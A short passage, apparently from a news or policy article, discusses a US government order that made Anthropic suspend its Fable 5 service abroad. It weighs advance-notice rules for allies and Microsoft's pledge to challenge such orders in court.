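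Allies could also ask for advance notice, a more modest request than special access. Christakis objects that the United States gave them none in June. A rule requiring officials to warn partner governments and give a reason, except in a real emergency, would let a hospital arrange a replacement before it lost a tool. Companies can also offer some protection. After an earlier quarrel over tariffs, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Anthropic made no such promise, and it complied the same evening its letter came. A lawsuit would probably not have kept Fable 5 online, but it might have forced Lutnick to explain the order before it ended.
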